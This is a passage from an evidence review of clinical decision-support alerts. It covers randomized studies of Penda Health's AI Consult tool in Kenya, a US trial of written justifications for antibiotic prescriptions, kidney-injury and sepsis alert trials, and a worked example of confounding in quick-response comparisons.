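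The software also improved between the two periods. During the first month, many simultaneous requests slowed the model's replies, and red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Penda's engineers rewrote the code so that replies took under three seconds on average. By March, clinicians also had a month's practice. A study that gave every clinician the repaired tool but coached only half of them would have separated the effect of coaching from the effects of better software and practice.

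One result does favour the alerts. In visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors were 31.5% less common in the AI group, about twice the reduction across all visits. Coaching that made clinicians more careful in general should have helped in other visits too. This evidence is only suggestive, because clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time, so the visits with red alerts were not quite alike in the two groups.

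The physicians on the panel judged only the written record. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. If a clinician asked about a cough but didn't record the answer, the panel might count that as an error in history-taking. An alert that prompted the clinician to write it down would remove the error without changing the patient's care. This could explain part of the large fall in history-taking errors. It is a weaker explanation for treatment errors, because the record lists the drugs the clinician prescribed.

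The alerts also took time. The median visit took clinicians 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. An extra 3.4 minutes per patient would add more than an hour to a day with 20 patients.

Korom and colleagues also report signs of learning. The share of visits in which the model's first check of some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it held steady at 45–50% among the others. Clinicians with the tool were thus avoiding problems before any alert about them appeared. They may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned to write the kind of note that the model passes. (OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.)

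Korom and colleagues considered two deaths during the study potentially preventable. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. Several red alerts called for a closer examination, but the clinician was in the comparison group and could not see them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had AI Consult. Several red alerts recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because this happened early in the first month, before the software recorded acknowledgments.

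### A later trial with patient health as its main outcome

Four days after that study ended, a larger group of researchers began a second one at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use of the tool, although Penda's usual audits, peer review and performance feedback continued. The trial therefore comes closer than the first study to measuring the effect of the alerts alone.

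The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group the clinician was in, decided which events counted as treatment failure.

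Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. But after statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction changed because the two groups had different mixes of patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%, respectively. The adjusted result is more informative because it accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, but it depends more on the statistical model.

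Neither result was statistically significant. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The trial's results make a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

The written records did improve. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 of them and was more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes highly when the clinician had the tool (odds ratios of about 1.7 for each). The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, announced the result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the panel rated what clinicians had written down.

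More direct measures of clinicians' decisions changed little. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the other. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or detection of malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small (the fever figures cover only 315 patients), so they could have missed real changes. In an unplanned analysis, Agweyu and colleagues found that spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost about 4 cents. Still, better notes with little visible change in treatment would fit with alerts that mainly improved documentation.

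The trial also shows that acknowledgment rates can be much higher than compliance rates. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, though they would have acknowledged close to 100% of the same pop-ups. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

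Even the 19.5% may overstate the alerts' effect, because some clinicians would have taken the recommended step anyway. In the first study, clinicians who saw no alerts began 45–50% of visits with a red check but ended only about 40% with one. Some of these silent alerts evidently cleared because the clinician carried on with the visit and filled in the rest of the record.

The lack of coaching may explain why the second study found so little effect on patients, but so might clinicians' earlier use of the tool. If many of the same clinicians took part in both studies, some members of the new comparison group had recently spent 11 weeks with AI Consult, and whatever they had learned would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The first study left open whether such learning lasts. If records show that clinicians who lost the tool continued to avoid red alerts, the learning lasted at least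 a few months.

The outcome may also be insensitive to better care. Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks whatever the clinician does, and some are unhappy with good decisions. In the first study, 12.3% of patients sought care elsewhere when physicians judged all their medicines appropriate, compared with 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate medicine. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may look for one elsewhere.

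The 14-day outcome can also miss harm that appears later, as a case reported by Michigan Public (2026) illustrates. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, which can be a sign of a heart defect. She credited AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If she had sent the child home, the parents might have noticed nothing unusual for the next two weeks, and the visit would have counted as a success in the trial. One clinician's recollection can't show how often this happens. Agweyu and colleagues note that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission and death.

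### Writing a reason for the prescription

Neither study at Penda tested a responsibility reminder. The closest field evidence comes from a trial in American primary care that did not involve AI, in which some clinicians had to justify certain antibiotic prescriptions in writing. The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and concerned colds, bronchitis, influenza and similar infections for which antibiotics do no good.

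Practices received one or more of three measures, or none, for 18 months. With "accountable justification", a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections was asked to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record as an antibiotic justification note that colleagues could read. If the clinician left the box empty, the record stated that no justification had been given. A clinician who cancelled the order didn't need a note. With "suggested alternatives", the software proposed treatments other than antibiotics. With "peer comparison", clinicians received a regular email comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Every group, including the control group, received education about the guidelines.

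The researchers followed the same clinicians for another year after the measures ended. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) reports the results, and CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the rates for each group. The table shows the share of visits for these infections that ended with an antibiotic prescription. The follow-up used its own statistical model, so its starting rates don't exactly match those at 18 months.

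| Group | Start of trial | After 18 months | Extra change compared with control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Start of follow-up year | End of follow-up year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) | 6.1% | 10.2% |
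| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Requiring physicians to give a reason changed what they prescribed, but no experiment has yet shown that a plain reminder of responsibility does the same. Prescribing fell by 18 points among clinicians who had to write justifications, but it also fell by 11 points among those who received only education and knew that they were in a study. Without a control group, a hospital that compared rates before and after introducing the prompt would have credited it with more than twice its real effect. In a much smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing fell by 8.0 points among three clinicians who had to give reasons and by 8.6 points among four who received no intervention.

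The justification prompt is also a far stronger measure than the sentence "You are responsible for this diagnosis". Clinicians are prompted for reasons before the order is final, and colleagues will see what they write, so the prompt meets several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability. It also adds work to the discouraged choice, so a tired clinician may cancel an antibiotic to avoid typing, without thinking any harder about the patient. The trial can't separate the effect of accountability from that of inconvenience.

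For colds and bronchitis, this hardly matters, because the researchers knew in advance which decision was wrong and required a justification for it. A hospital that uses AI advice doesn't know which recommendations are wrong, so requiring a reason only for overrides could push clinicians to follow mistaken advice as well as correct advice. The trial is good evidence that requiring a justification can move decisions in a chosen direction, but it offers no evidence that doing so would help clinicians tell right advice from wrong.

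### After the prompts disappeared

Much of the justification prompt's effect disappeared within a year of its removal. At the start of the follow-up year, clinicians who had written justifications prescribed antibiotics 8.1 points less often than the control group. By the end, the gap was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. It narrowed because their own prescribing rose by about 4 points while the control group's continued to fall.

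The effect of peer comparison lasted better, with its advantage over the control group shrinking from 9.4 to 5.5 points but remaining statistically significant. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly notice when a prompt disappears, while the peer comparison emails may have led them to see careful prescribing as part of who they were. Debra Goff, an infection specialist who was not involved in the trial, told CIDRAP that people comply when they know someone is watching. That fits the results during the trial, but it doesn't explain why the emails still had an effect after the watching stopped.

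Even the effect of feedback from colleagues partly wears off. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* examined 260,900 visits to 29 practices that had received an educational session and comparisons with their peers. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 35.2% of visits beforehand, 23.0% during the programme and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped. About half of the improvement lasted, though there was no control group to show what would have happened without the programme.

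Penda told clinicians how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. In the American trial, this kind of peer comparison worked without any message at the moment of decision, so some of the improvement that followed Penda's coaching might have come from the comparison itself. The American results also suggest that a hospital would need to keep a justification prompt switched on for as long as it wants the effect. Clinicians were still responding to the prompt after 18 months, but it appeared far less often than a reminder at every sign-off would.

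Suggestions of better treatments had a less certain effect in the American trial, and a newer experiment helps show why they are hard to judge. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) describes how 402 American primary-care physicians considered two written cases, one about referring a patient with hip arthritis for surgery and one about opioids for back pain. They could continue the current plan or choose an alternative shown in a mock record. When the record showed one alternative, 44% of physicians chose it, compared with 62% who chose an alternative when it showed two or more.

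Part of that increase could have occurred simply because physicians had more options. A physician who picked at random would leave the current plan half of the time with one alternative and two-thirds of the time with two, an increase of about 17 points, compared with the 18 observed. But random choice would also produce further increases with three or four alternatives, and the researchers found none. The physicians made these decisions on paper. Every physician saw at least one suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether suggestions are better than none.

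### Sepsis and kidney-injury alerts

Case-risk alerts have a longer history in hospitals than AI advice does, but relatively few studies evaluate them in use. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research published up to February 2025. Of 20 studies that evaluated a system, only eight did so live or prospectively. Seven relied entirely on old records, so they could not show how clinicians responded.

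The best-known cautionary evidence comes from a randomized trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Perry Wilson and colleagues published the trial in the *BMJ* in 2021. It covered 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. A simple rule based on blood tests identified the patients, and for a random half, a pop-up appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney damage, compared with 20.9% of the other patients.

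At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts. These hospitals contributed only 765 patients, and the researchers could not trace the deaths to any change in care, so the result may be partly or wholly due to chance. It is still a reason not to assume that an accurate alert is harmless. Clinicians who learn of a kidney injury may stop a drug that the patient needs or give fluid that the patient can't tolerate.

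A more recent trial, published in *JAMA* in December 2024, had a better result. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested an alert for possible sepsis on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with about 60,000 patients. The wards switched the alert on at different times, in random order. After adjustment, patients were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on. This alert also used a simple rule, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, so the result is better evidence for case-risk alerts in general than for AI. The trials' results may differ partly because sepsis has clear, urgent treatments, such as antibiotics, whereas most kidney injuries have no comparable treatment.

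### Why quick responses don't prove that an alert works

Some of the most favourable figures for AI alerts come from a weaker comparison. In *Nature Medicine* in 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on TREWS, a machine-learning system that warned of sepsis at five American hospitals. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. Because every patient had an alert, the study compared quick responses with slow ones, and which patients got a quick response was not random.

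An invented example shows how this can mislead. A hospital's software flags 1,000 patients with sepsis. Half have textbook symptoms, and 8% of them die. The other half have confusing symptoms on top of other illnesses, and 20% of them die. Suppose that answering the alert has no effect on any patient. Clinicians quickly answer 80% of the alerts for textbook patients, because the diagnosis is obvious, but only 30% of the alerts for patients with confusing symptoms.

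| Patients | Alert answered quickly | Alert answered late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook symptoms | 400 patients, 32 deaths | 100 patients, 8 deaths |
| Confusing symptoms | 150 patients, 30 deaths | 350 patients, 70 deaths |
| Total | 550 patients, 62 deaths (11.3%) | 450 patients, 78 deaths (17.3%) |

Mortality is 6 points lower after a quick response, even though the responses saved nobody. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age, blood pressure and other illnesses, as Adams and colleagues did. They can't adjust fully for how puzzling a patient looked at the bedside or how many nurses were on the ward that night. A well-staffed ward may both answer alerts sooner and give better care otherwise. Timing is also a problem, because a patient who dies within the first hour may die before anyone could have answered the alert.

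Even if quick treatment did save lives, this comparison wouldn't show that the alert caused the quick treatment. Many clinicians who confirmed the alert within three hours might have been about to treat the patient anyway. To measure the alert's effect, researchers need a group of similar patients whose clinicians received no alert. The kidney trial and both studies at Penda had such a group.

Within Penda's clinics, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits whose last diagnosis check was red and in 21% of those that ended in green. Better clinicians may clear more alerts and make fewer mistakes, and easier patients may produce fewer alerts in the first place, so this comparison also can't establish that clearing a red alert prevents errors. The colours did indicate where errors were more likely, but a green result was limited reassurance, since about one in five of those visits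 still had a diagnostic error.
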